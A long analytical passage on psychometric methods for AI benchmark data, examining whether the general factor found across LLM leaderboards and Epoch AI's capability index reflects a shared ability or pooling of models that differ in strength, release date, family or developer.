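Comparing the intercepts of older and newer models is a further check. Suppose two benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, and newer models are one standard deviation higher on the factor. The newer models should then lead by 0.8 standard deviations on the first benchmark and 0.6 on the second. If they lead by 0.8 and 1.6, the factor explains only 0.6 of the 1.6. Developers may have trained the newer models specifically for the second benchmark.

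These statistical models need enough test takers in every group. With six benchmarks and no equality requirements, a one-factor model has six loadings, six remainder variances and six intercepts to estimate for each group. In a group of 20 AI models, a test that finds no significant difference may lack the power to detect one. Even a precise finding of equal loadings doesn't prove that the factor is the same ability in both groups, as Maraun and Heene argued.

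The analyst also has to know which AI models belong to which group. A mixture factor model doesn't require this. It estimates the groups along with the loadings, and calculates each AI model's probability of belonging to each group. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* places both methods in a larger class of methods that divide a mixed population into subpopulations, each with its own statistical model.

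Estimating unknown groups usually takes a large sample. *Tutorial* (2023), a guide to sample sizes for subgroup analysis, used simulations to find rough minimums for detecting two groups. For Gaussian mixture models, a simpler relative of mixture factor models, the minimums ranged from 30 test takers per group with 14 variables to 1,500 per group with 1,296 variables, depending on how strongly the groups differed. A table of 60 AI models might therefore be enough to detect two groups that are far apart, but probably not two that differ only moderately. A mixture factor model must also estimate loadings, so it is likely to need more data.

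Mixture models can also find groups that don't exist. They usually assume normal scores inside each group, so one population with skewed scores may look like two normal ones. Ceilings create this kind of skew. The models may also split steady progress over several years into an "old" and a "new" group. Mixture models also cannot separate groups with identical score distributions, which one set per test taker can produce.

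### Model families and near-duplicates

Near-duplicate models make the table's rows dependent. One solution is to include random effects for families. The statistical model treats each AI model's factor value as its family's average plus an individual deviation, and estimates how much each part varies. If nearly all the variation lies between families, the table is weak evidence about differences between models from the same family.

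Hardy and colleagues used random effects for contributors, the people and organisations that submitted models to a leaderboard. Each contributor had a separate effect on the general factor and on each benchmark's specific factor, and the analysis also controlled for model size. The contributor effects account for one company submitting many similar models. But if a hundred contributors each fine-tune the same base model, an analysis with only contributor effects treats their results as independent, so it matters how models are grouped into families.

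A simpler safeguard is to resample whole families when calculating confidence intervals, as Desai and colleagues did for their correlations. If one family creates a correlation, the estimate will change considerably between samples that include it and samples that don't. Resampling doesn't correct the estimate, so a large family can still bias it.

Removing near-duplicate models before the analysis reduces the bias they cause. The analyst can keep one randomly chosen model per family, estimate the factor, then redraw the models and repeat this many times. Each estimate then uses fewer models, and these may still differ greatly in strength.

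Published records of which models derive from which are often incomplete, but comparing models' answers to individual questions can help identify copies. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined variants of one base model made with QLoRA, a fine-tuning method. The tuning changed the model very little, and the variants' errors correlated at about 0.90 with one another and with the base model's.

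That figure comes from questions pooled across tasks, which can raise the correlation. If all the models do worse on one task than on another, their errors will coincide more often on that task, even if the errors are otherwise unrelated. The law of total covariance applies here too, with questions in place of test takers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* therefore separates the covariance within tasks from the covariance between them. A search for copies is likewise better done by comparing models within one benchmark at a time.

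Models can make similar errors without shared ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Removing known copies therefore leaves some dependence between the models in the table, and a strict rule for excluding models with similar answers could remove strong models that developers built separately.

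### Which check fits which kind of mixing

| Check | Mixing it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beauducel–Hilger index | Prompt sets mixed within test takers | One set per test taker; related sets; most mixing in small tables |
| Giving every model both sets | Unrelated prompt sets in either arrangement | Unrelated sets that correlate because the models differ in strength |
| Correlations within groups | Pooled sizes, release dates or developers | Differences that remain inside a group; a real factor hidden by range restriction |
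| Controlling for size and date | Gradual differences in strength | Causes that size and date measure poorly |
| Multi-group factor model | Known groups with different loadings or unexplained leads | Different abilities with equal loadings |
| Mixture factor model | Unknown groups with clearly different scores | Groups with identical score distributions |
| Random effects for families | Factor variation that lies mainly between families | Copies with different family labels |
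| Removing near-duplicates | Large families that dominate the table | Differences in strength among the remaining models |

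## Leaderboards where every model answers the same questions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, runs the Open LLM Leaderboard. It gives every submitted model the same questions and marks the answers with the same software. Each column of the score table therefore covers one fixed list of questions, so different prompt sets cannot be mixed unknowingly. The rows can still mix weak and strong models, near-duplicates, and models that score well for different reasons.

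Three large studies of this leaderboard's data found a strong general factor. None of them reports how the benchmarks correlate among models of similar size or within one model family, so they don't show how much of the factor comes from pooling models of different strength.

### The first large claim

Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models in March 2024. A clustering program removed slight variations of the same model, which left 2,680. Another 264 had disappeared from the site three months later, and one was listed twice, which left 2,415. They drew two smaller samples from these. For the first, they used names and parameter counts to judge which models were distinct, and kept 1,599. For the second, a program treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names were no more than 20 single-character edits apart, which left 591.

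All three samples gave very similar results, which is good evidence that the removed variants did not create the factor. But the rule that produced the 591-model sample is a crude test of whether models are related. Any two names of 20 characters or fewer are within 20 edits of each other, so the rule can discard unrelated models of equal size. It can also keep two fine-tunes of one base model if their names are long and different. The 591 rows therefore probably contain less information than 591 independent models would.

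All 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

Part of this gap comes from measurement error. The median reliability of the model tests was 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for this error would raise a typical human correlation from 0.475 to about 0.61, but the models' average only to about 0.75.

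The narrow range of tests may explain some of the rest. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, as Ilić and Gignac acknowledge. They reply that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of human intelligence tests, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Before the analysis, they also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is common practice in test construction, but it removes questions on which otherwise strong models do badly. It probably raised the correlations between tests a little, as well as those within them.

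### One factor was not enough

Ilić and Gignac had planned a different model, with a general factor above four abilities: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They abandoned it because the fitted model gave two of the abilities negative remainder variances, and a variance cannot be negative.

They then tried a single factor, which parallel analysis recommended, but it fit poorly. The one-factor model scored 0.81 on the Tucker–Lewis index, where 1 is a perfect fit and they required 0.95. The two-factor model scored 0.87, but its solution was unstable, with a loading of 1.07 for HellaSwag.

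The model Ilić and Gignac finally accepted has a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests whose scores still correlate after accounting for those factors. One pair is the two history tests, which correlate at 0.97. Another is HellaSwag and the sentence-completion test Winogrande, which correlate at 0.95 although the original plan assigned them to different abilities. They added the third pair, two mathematics tests, after seeing in the software's output that it would improve the fit. The final fit index was 0.98. Since they chose this structure after seeing the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

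The same pattern appears in a larger sample. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed benchmark totals separately for the leaderboard's two versions. The first version covered 3,792 models and included MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K. The second covered 1,543 models on six harder benchmarks, and Federiakin analysed its scores both raw and corrected for guessing. The paper does not mention removing near-duplicates.

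The table below gives the general factor's share of the variance, calculated from Federiakin's loadings for the one-factor models. It also gives the RMSEA, a measure of misfit that Federiakin considers acceptable below 0.08.

| Data | Factor's share of variance | RMSEA with one factor | Correlated remainders added | RMSEA afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 77% | 0.30 | 2 | 0.21 |
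| Second version, raw scores | 59% | 0.13 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Second version, corrected for guessing | 54% | 0.09 | 4 | 0.05 |

The factor explains more of the variance in the first version than in the second, but the one-factor model fits the first version worse. For example, the loadings of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, imply a correlation of about 0.61, but the two benchmarks correlate at only about 0.46 in Federiakin's revised model. Federiakin never reached an acceptable fit for the first version, because adding a third correlated remainder produced a negative remainder variance for one benchmark.

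The two analyses of the second version also differ in which correlations between tests the factor leaves unexplained. Only two of these correlations appear in both. One is a negative correlation between MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, and IFEval, which tests whether models obey instructions such as ending with an exact phrase. Federiakin suggests that developers may tune some models for strict compliance and others for open-ended reasoning.

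The poor fit of a single factor rules out only the simplest kind of mixing, in which benchmark scores are uncorrelated within each of two groups. A single factor would fit that mixture exactly, so these tables must contain some other structure. That structure could exist alongside a large gap between weak and strong models.

Federiakin notes that factor analysis assumes the same loadings for every model, and that models with different architectures or training data may not share them. The paper proposes mixture factor models and tests of invariance as future work. The study therefore excludes mixed prompt sets but does not test for any kind of mixing among the models.

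### Scores in two clumps

The shape of Ilić and Gignac's score distributions suggests that differences between weak and strong models contributed a lot to some of their correlations. The relevant statistic is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, −1.2 for scores spread evenly over a range, and −2 for two equal clumps with nothing between them.

In their table it is −1.61 for European history and −1.64 for US history. For three composites of knowledge questions (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts), it is between −1.47 and −1.54. On US history, half the models scored above 79%, but the average was 65%. A large minority must have scored far lower, many of them probably close to the 25% expected from guessing.

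If two equal groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the excess kurtosis is −2 times the square of the share of variance that lies between the groups. A value of −1.6 corresponds to a share of 0.89. Two such tests would correlate at 0.89 even if they were unrelated within each group. The two history tests and the three knowledge composites correlate with one another at 0.94 to 0.99.

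The five mathematics tests show much less clumping, and they correlate at only 0.64 on average. Some of that difference is due to their lower reliability, since most are short. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two tests made from the same set of elementary mathematics questions. Correcting for unreliability raises it only to 0.44.

The two clumps could reflect two distinct kinds of model, but a single continuous factor could also produce them. If scores on a test rise steeply over a narrow range of ability, most models will score near the bottom or the top. In either case, the correlations between the history and knowledge tests mostly reflect whether models can answer such questions at all, and much less the differences between models that can.

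Ilić and Gignac have published their data, so other researchers could recompute the correlations using only the models that score well above chance. This would show how much the correlations depend on this divide.

### Six structures and shuffled labels

Hardy and colleagues analysed individual questions from the leaderboard's second version. Their data contain about 88 million answers from 4,287 models to more than 20,000 questions. Fitting a factor model to so many questions at once is impractical, so they drew a small random sample of questions from each of the six benchmarks, fitted six competing structures to it, and repeated this 400 times.

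In the bifactor model, each question depends on the general factor and on one factor specific to its benchmark, and all these factors are uncorrelated. The other structures add or remove connections. In the hierarchical model, for example, the general factor affects questions only through the benchmark factors.

The researchers also shuffled the benchmark labels, so that a "mathematics" factor might cover questions about law, stories and science. If a structure fits better only because the benchmarks measure different things, shuffling should remove that advantage.

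The table uses the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than one with no correlations. The last column gives the chance that a structure gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where both answers were hidden during fitting.

| Structure | Fit with real labels | Fit with shuffled labels | Prediction of hidden answers |
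|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The benchmarks clearly have a lot in common, since six unrelated factors reproduce the correlations very badly. But those six factors predict hidden answers as well as the bifactor model does. An AI model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide to the hidden ones, so successful prediction is not evidence of a general factor here.

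A single factor is not sufficient either, because the bifactor model fitted significantly better in every sample of questions. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model to the most flexible structure, which fits the correlations best but predicts hidden answers poorly.

Shuffling the labels makes the benchmark factors look less meaningful. The bifactor model's fit exceeds the one-factor model's by 0.08 with real labels and by 0.04 with random labels, so nearly half its advantage comes from having extra factors of any kind. Four of the six benchmark factors are also hard to measure once the general factor is taken out, with reliabilities below 0.30. Only the IFEval and mathematics factors have reliabilities above 0.60.

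Shuffling or resampling the questions cannot show whether the general factor comes from pooling, because both procedures leave the set of models unchanged. If strong models beat weak ones on almost every question, a general factor will appear in almost every sample of questions, however the questions are labelled. The comparison of the six structures also treats each submission as a separate case, because controls for contributor and size are added only later.

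Hardy and colleagues caution that bifactor models, the type that fit best here, tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data by absorbing correlations that have other causes. Nobody has established whether the same happens with language models.

All six structures still underestimated some of the correlations between questions from different benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues show how a hidden trait could produce this. Suppose models differ in how well they follow the required answer format, and this affects two questions with strengths b₁ and b₂. If the trait has variance σ² and is unrelated to the abilities in the factor model, it adds b₁b₂σ² to the covariance of the two questions. This is the case where models score well for different reasons. The leftover correlations are consistent with it, but overlapping content would produce them too.

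### What contributors and tuning add

Later in the same study, Hardy and colleagues measured how much groups of models differ by dividing the variance in benchmark scores among the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture (the base model and its generation) and the deployment type, which covers tuning, merging and compression. Differences in benchmark difficulty account for 43% of the variance but have no effect on correlations.

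In the other groupings, as with developers, one group's lead over another strengthens the general factor if it appears on all benchmarks and weakens it if it varies between them.

| Grouping | Variance from differences shared by all benchmarks | Variance from differences that depend on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 4.9% |

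Contributors differ mainly in overall strength, so pooling them strengthens the general factor, whereas deployment types differ mainly in where their strengths lie. For example, models that use a chat template, which presents each question as a message in a conversation, score much higher than other models on the IFEval factor and lower on the MuSR factor, but differ little on the general one. This agrees with the negative relation that Federiakin found, but both studies use the same leaderboard, so neither independently confirms the other.

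The contributor figures need some care because Hardy and colleagues define a contributor by the account that submitted the model and by whether the model and its base model are still available. The category therefore reflects data, computing budgets and record-keeping as well as skill in training. Models from the same family are also spread across contributors, because many accounts submit fine-tunes of the same base model.

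### A stable size slope is not a test for pooling

Ilić and Gignac relate the general factor to model size, as do Hardy and colleagues. In the earlier study, the number of parameters correlated with the factor at 0.54 among 577 models, excluding two very large outliers. The rank correlation was 0.62. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor changed with model size, controlling for contributor and deployment type. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. The MMLU-Pro factor, which reflects performance on a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52. The other five benchmark factors changed by between −0.08 and +0.13.

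The general factor's slope of 1.05 has a reliability of 0.97, calculated as the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and the slope's variance between samples of questions. This implies a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so the slope hardly depends on which questions the researchers drew.

That does not show that a general factor exists among models of the same size. Suppose larger models do better on every question and nothing else connects the benchmarks. The general factor would then be size. Its slope would be almost the same in every sample of questions, and its reliability would be close to 1, but the benchmarks would be uncorrelated among models of equal size.

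Model size accounts for 26% of the variance in scores after differences in benchmark difficulty are removed. Raw scores have a less consistent relationship with size than the general factor does. Their average slope against size has a reliability of only 0.53 across benchmarks, contributors and other groupings, because scores rise much more with size on some benchmarks and for some contributors' models than for others.

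### The top of the ranking

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models on the general factor, estimated with the controls, and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's. The two rankings correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one of the about 43 models in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

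The top 1% changes much more between the two rankings than the correlation suggests, even though some reshuffling is inevitable in such a narrow group. If the scores behind the rankings followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.86 would leave about half of the top 1% in place. The highest-ranked models must therefore differ from the rest in some way. Gains on particular benchmarks are a plausible explanation, since tuning for IFEval or mathematics can raise a leaderboard average without raising the general factor. The controls may also have moved some models, because the estimates adjust for size, contributor and deployment type.

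Hardy and colleagues conclude that noise from how models are submitted and tuned affects the top positions most. The general factor and the leaderboard average are therefore not interchangeable for someone choosing between leading models, even though they give largely similar results across all the models.

### Correlations among models of similar size

None of the three studies reports correlations within size bands, but Ilić and Gignac's published figures allow a rough estimate. Two tests with their average loading of 0.81 correlate at 0.66. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, which correlates with size at 0.54, each test correlates with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44. Controlling for size then lowers the correlation between the tests to 0.57, or to 0.54 using the rank correlation with size, so most of the correlation remains.

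In Kearns's thesis, controlling for model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. We would expect this drop if size correlated at about 0.55 with every task, which is close to the correlation Ilić and Gignac found between size and the general factor. Size therefore explains some, but far from all, of the shared variation in both cases.

A correlation adjusted for model size is still an average over models of every size, so it can hide differences between them. For example, mathematics and story reasoning scores remained positively correlated across the whole leaderboard with size held constant, but were strongly negatively correlated among models of similar size in Sha and Zhao's subset. The negative correlation comes from only one pair of benchmarks and an unusual selection of models.

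Size is also an imperfect measure of strength, so controlling for it can leave part of the correlation that pooling creates. Ilić and Gignac note that a larger model needs proportionally more training data to benefit from its size, and they didn't have training data figures for most of their models.

The leaderboard contains enough models to compare fine-tunes of the same base model. These share its original training data and usually its size, so correlations among them would not depend on differences in either. Positive correlations across all the benchmarks would be strong evidence that the general factor does not come only from pooling weak and strong models. Low correlations would be harder to interpret. They could result from the narrower range, and they would mainly reflect what fine-tuning changes, while a general ability acquired in the original training could be nearly the same in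 every fine-tune.

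## Tables compiled across developers and years

The Open LLM Leaderboard covers only open models, which one company tests on a fixed list of questions. To include commercial models, or to compare models from 2019 with those from 2025, researchers must compile tables of scores from many sources. These tables have gaps because few models have been tested on every benchmark. They also combine scores from different set-ups under one benchmark name and cover a wide range of release dates, so both kinds of mixing are possible.

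### A first component of 90%

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most of the scores come from the developers' own technical reports and model cards. The paper reports that 42% of the cells are filled, but its count of 246 scores in 546 cells gives 45%. The gaps follow a pattern, because early models have no scores on benchmarks that did not yet exist and developers often stop reporting old benchmarks for new models.

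The five core benchmarks are MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, which asks models to write short programs. Only 19 models have scores on all five. The first principal component explains 90% of the variance in their scores. It gives the benchmarks almost equal weights, so the formula r + (1 − r)/p implies an average correlation of about 0.88.

The result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the analysis includes. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro as a sixth benchmark, only nine models had scores on all six, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell to 62%. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.04. With so few models, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the new benchmark and how much from losing ten models.

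Krakauer also tested how much of the component comes from progress over time. A linear trend in release date explains between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. If date were the only link between these two benchmarks, they would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. After Krakauer subtracted the trend from every benchmark, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance.

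Steady progress over time therefore explains some but not all of the general factor. The remaining correlations could come from pooling weak and strong models, because models with the same release date can differ greatly in strength. For example, the table includes the large, medium and small models of one generation, Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to control for size.

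### Four release periods

Krakauer then divided the models into four release periods and analysed each period separately. Krakauer left GPQA Diamond out of this analysis, which raised the number of complete rows to 22.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Lowest possible first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 50% |
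| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 25% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 25% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 33% |

Krakauer interprets these figures as the rise and fall of a general factor. On this account, the factor was strongest while every developer was building larger versions of much the same model, and it weakened as developers turned to specialised training, step-by-step reasoning and tools.

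The first and last periods contain too few models to support this. Four models leave at most three components, for the reason given earlier. Together they explain all the variance, so the largest explains at least a third of it, even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. With three models there are only two components, and the larger explains at least half.

Chance usually raises the figure well above this minimum. If four benchmarks are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, the first component explains on average about 72% of the variance with three models and 60% with four. The observed 79% and 64% are therefore close to what unrelated benchmarks would produce.

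In an appendix, Krakauer checks the other periods with parallel analysis, using 10,000 shuffled versions of each table. In the second period, the first component explains 92% of the variance, above the 61% threshold that only 5% of shuffled tables exceed. In the third, it explains 80%, and the threshold is 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period's four models are too few for this test, so the fall to 64% in that period describes only those models.

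None of the tables tested in the appendix has a significant second component. The main text still suggests a second factor in the first and last periods, because the second component there appears to capture more variance than a single benchmark has. For the first period, this is a scaling error. The paper gives the second component a variance of 1.24, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. But if the first component explains 79% of the total variance of 4 and there are only two components, the second explains the other 21%, or 0.84.

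The remaining fall, from 92% to 80%, is between the two middle periods. For any one pair of benchmarks, the difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 is smaller than its standard error with samples of eight and seven models. Range restriction, a narrower spread of scores, could also explain the fall. If a single factor produced all the correlations, they would drop from 0.90 to 0.73 when the spread shrank to 61% of its earlier size. Some shrinkage is likely, because the third period is less than half as long as the second and its models score closer to the ceiling.

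Krakauer argues that progress over time cannot explain the fall, because each period spans only a few months. But the second period lasts 13 months, and Krakauer estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year.

The high correlations within the two middle periods are better evidence than the change between them. Among models released within six months of one another, benchmark scores still correlated at 0.73 on average, so differences in release date cannot be the only source of the general factor. Differences in strength among models released around the same time could still be a source.

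### What is left after removing the first component

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five core benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one skill partly by losing some of another.

The method's arithmetic alone produces that average. After the subtraction, each model's five leftover scores, multiplied by the component's weights, must add up to zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must therefore be below it on at least one other. If the weights and the leftover variances are equal, the variance of the sum is proportional to 5 + 20r, where r is the average correlation. Since the sum is always zero, its variance is zero and r must be −0.25. Krakauer found almost exactly this average.

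The same problem affects the comparison between periods. Four pairs of benchmarks had negative leftover correlations in both middle periods, which Krakauer takes as evidence of a lasting trade-off. But with four benchmarks, the average leftover correlation has to be about −0.33, so most pairs will be negative in any period.

Leftover scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and those on GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, but those on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. Krakauer infers from these differences that one group of benchmarks measures reasoning and another measures carrying out routine steps.

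Differences in difficulty could produce the same grouping. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, so scores on them rose first and then levelled off near the ceiling, while scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond were still rising. A single ability could produce both patterns. But a principal component fits every score as a straight-line function of that ability, so after it is removed, the remaining variation in the two easy benchmarks would be positively correlated with each other and negatively correlated with that in the two hard ones.

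### Epoch AI's single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows for such curves. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units below it scores 12%.

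This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model only a hard one, and a third model both. The third model's two scores show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty, so the other two models can be placed on the same scale. A program fits all the scores at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared errors. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

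Linking models in this way works only if all the benchmarks measure much the same ability. If coding and vision were unrelated, linking a model through coding benchmarks could place it far from where vision benchmarks would. Ho and colleagues assume a single ability for simplicity and acknowledge that this assumption isn't strictly true. Because the index is built on that assumption, it summarises benchmark scores, but its existence is not evidence of a general factor.

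The index's good fit is some evidence for a general factor. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explain 81% of the variance on average. But the researchers estimated the capabilities from the same scores, and the table includes models of very different strength. If many unrelated skills improved together over time, one scale would also fit well.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 within subject categories and 0.68 across them. If the categories measured unrelated abilities and all the models were equally strong, the correlations across categories would be near zero. But pooling over time could produce a correlation of 0.68, as it does for a five-year table in the earlier example of steady yearly progress.

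Epoch AI's warning about wide time ranges therefore applies to the main result as well as to a few unusual benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts METR Time Horizons, which covers models from 2019 to 2025, with Fiction.liveBench, whose models all date from December 2024 or later and may rank differently on other benchmarks. The individual correlations are also imprecise, since some pairs of benchmarks may share only five models. With five independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98.

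The current index requires at least four benchmark scores per model and draws on Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI warns that developers may report only favourable results, and uses its own tests and the leaderboards to limit this bias. Selective reporting could strengthen a general factor if some developers inflate all their scores, or weaken it if each developer reports only the benchmarks on which its models do best.

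### "Claudiness" and other dimensions

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. It includes only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance, compared with 90% in Krakauer's table. A narrower range of dates could explain part of the gap, but this table also contains more varied benchmarks, including video questions and computer games.

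Epoch AI filled the gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models. This probably strengthens the main components, because the estimates repeat patterns already present in the other scores.

The second component is borderline significant. Models score high on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

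This factor looks like a result of pooling developers. If Claude models score higher than other developers' models on agentic tasks and lower on vision, the between-group covariance of the two skills is negative, and a component that contrasts them appears even if the skills are unrelated among models from the same developer. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of the single-scale model. Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

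Newer models still differ in this way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 led, 167 to 164.

Epoch AI uses the second component, Claudiness, to ask why benchmarks correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

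A 2026 extension of the index replaces the single scale with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It also adds groups of people as test takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The four scales predict left-out scores much better than one scale does, but this isn't clear evidence that AI models differ in four ways. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Pooling people with models can therefore create a second dimension even if one scale describes the models well.

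The scale for older tests has a similar problem. The benchmarks most typical of it have no results for models newer than mid-2024, so the scale partly reflects when the tests were in use. Only 6% of the cells in the table contain scores, and repeated runs of the analysis gave inconsistent results for the four scales until the researchers added assumptions. One assumption was that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last, which builds progress over time into the estimates.

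### 156 models from one testing firm

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a factor analysis of 156 models. All its scores come from Artificial Analysis, so differing set-ups are less of a concern. The researchers chose ten benchmarks that each had results for more than 100 models. A single factor explains 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond.

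Using one source does not address pooling, because the researchers analysed all 156 models together and reported no separate results by size, date or developer. As shown earlier, two groups of models could produce the same factor if their average scores differed enough, even if benchmark scores were uncorrelated within each group.

The same study offers a small test of the deep and contingent worlds. Epoch AI suggested checking whether a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training correlates with general capability. The researchers adapted three psychological tests, of abstract reasoning, spatial working memory and mental flexibility, and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the score on abstract picture puzzles correlated at only 0.09. If the ten models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval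 for the puzzle correlation is about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could still be substantial.

### How much mixing these correlations would require

Each column in these tables holds one named benchmark, with mostly the same published questions for every model. This is a good reason to reject a mixture in which a computer fills each column's questions from two equally common, unrelated prompt sets. The size of the correlations is a weaker reason. Under such a mixture, single questions could correlate at no more than 0.50, the square of the 0.71 limit on loadings. The typical correlations in all these tables are higher, but benchmark scores are totals, which can correlate much more strongly than single questions.

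Different prompts and tools are a more realistic concern. Suppose the benchmarks are unrelated, but each developer's set-up adds a fixed bonus to all its models' scores. If scores under a single set-up have a variance of 1, the bonuses would need a variance of r/(1 − r) to produce a correlation of r. The same formula applies to pooling two groups of different strength, so the table below also gives the gap that two groups of equal size would need, in within-group standard deviations.

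| Data | Typical correlation | Variance of set-up bonuses needed | Gap between groups needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | 0.88 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Krakauer, after removing the time trend | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks in different categories | 0.68 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 156 models from Artificial Analysis | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Differences in set-up are very unlikely to be this large. Their effects would have to vary at least twice as much as scores do under one set-up, and in the same direction on every benchmark, but agent software helps mainly with coding. Developers also mostly run the same published benchmarks, though any correlation would be possible if they each used entirely different questions.

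A gap of about three standard deviations between weak and strong models is much more plausible in tables that cover several years and many model sizes, so the correlations in the last three rows could come largely from pooling. The first row would need a gap of more than five standard deviations, but that estimate is imprecise because Krakauer's table has only 19 models. These calculations do not show that the benchmarks are unrelated among similar models, and a general ability could produce the same figures.

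### Similar index scores and real work

Comparing models with similar index scores removes most of the difference in strength. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Correlations do not depend on average scores, so this result alone is not evidence against a general factor.

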